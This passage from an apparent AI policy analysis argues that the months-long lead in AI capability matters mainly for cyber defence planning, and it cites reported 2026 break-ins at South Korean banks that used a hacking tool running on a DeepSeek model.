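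Estimates of the lead in months are still useful for some purposes. A lead in cyberattack capability gives governments and businesses time to strengthen their defences before similar tools spread, as The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* explains. For someone planning those defences, how capable the trailing models already are matters far more than whether the controls produced the lead. The House committees describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. That model was presumably months behind the frontier at the time.
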